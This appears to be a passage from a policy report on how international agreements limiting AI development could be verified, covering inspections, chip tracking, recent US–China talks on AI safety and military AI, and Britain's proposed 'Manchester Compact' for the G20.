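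Physical access can replace some of the missing verification technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives this as a reason for optimism, and suggests letting inspectors into data centres where better devices aren't ready. But greater access also exposes more secrets, so this works only where inspectors can check compliance without revealing too much. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 study, adds that states were probably less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they prioritised AI's dangers less. That may change as the dangers become more pressing.

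Both plans require governments to do some monitoring of their own, and to let others check the result:

| Task | What the state has to do at home | What its rivals have to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the chips | Find them all, including smuggled ones | No large group is missing, even from military sites |
| Limit training | Record what its data centres run | The records are true and complete |
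| Restrict research | Know who can do frontier research | No secret programme employs them |
| Hear from staff | Avoid tracking people who talk to inspectors | Staff can speak without punishment |

The draft treaty requires all four, while Baker and colleagues' methods could support a narrower agreement that did not restrict research. A closely monitored state would have an advantage in the domestic work for the first three rows, though chip records and trained inspectors would matter more than street cameras. In the last row, the state must refrain from using an ability it has. Barnett notes that even a state that honestly tracks all its chips must let rivals verify this. Likewise, a state with no secret research programmes still needs a way to show that it has none.

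An agreement might not make anyone safer even if compliance is verified. For example, inspectors might confirm that every training run stayed below a limit that was set too high. Baker and colleagues treat choosing effective rules as a separate problem.

### The talks so far

By early December 2026, China and the United States had agreed to talk about AI's dangers but had not agreed to limit its development. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they scheduled a November dialogue on AI at the September summit that produced the hotline for AI incidents. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would include sharing test methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

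Trump and Xi took different public positions in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against rules that could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control. According to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they did agree that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. But Bessent also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to chips that same week.

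Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge would be extremely hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a human's involvement in a decision could mean an hour of careful thought or one press of a button. A foreign inspector could tell the difference only by watching a military command at work, which no government is likely to allow.

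Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
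- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The aims on reporting and independent checks come closest to verification, but the announcement does not say who would choose the experts or what would happen to a country that refused them entry. Britain has offered other countries help from its AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Such an outside body could ease the trade-off if it told each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to trust it, and China may doubt the neutrality of an institute that tests Chinese models jointly with the American government. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the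 support of both the United States and China.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami. Sharing test methods would be a modest step, but each government could check the other's work by running the same test on the same open-weight model. This would require no inspectors and put few secrets at risk. The hotline is harder to check, because silence could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that someone has decided not to report a problem.
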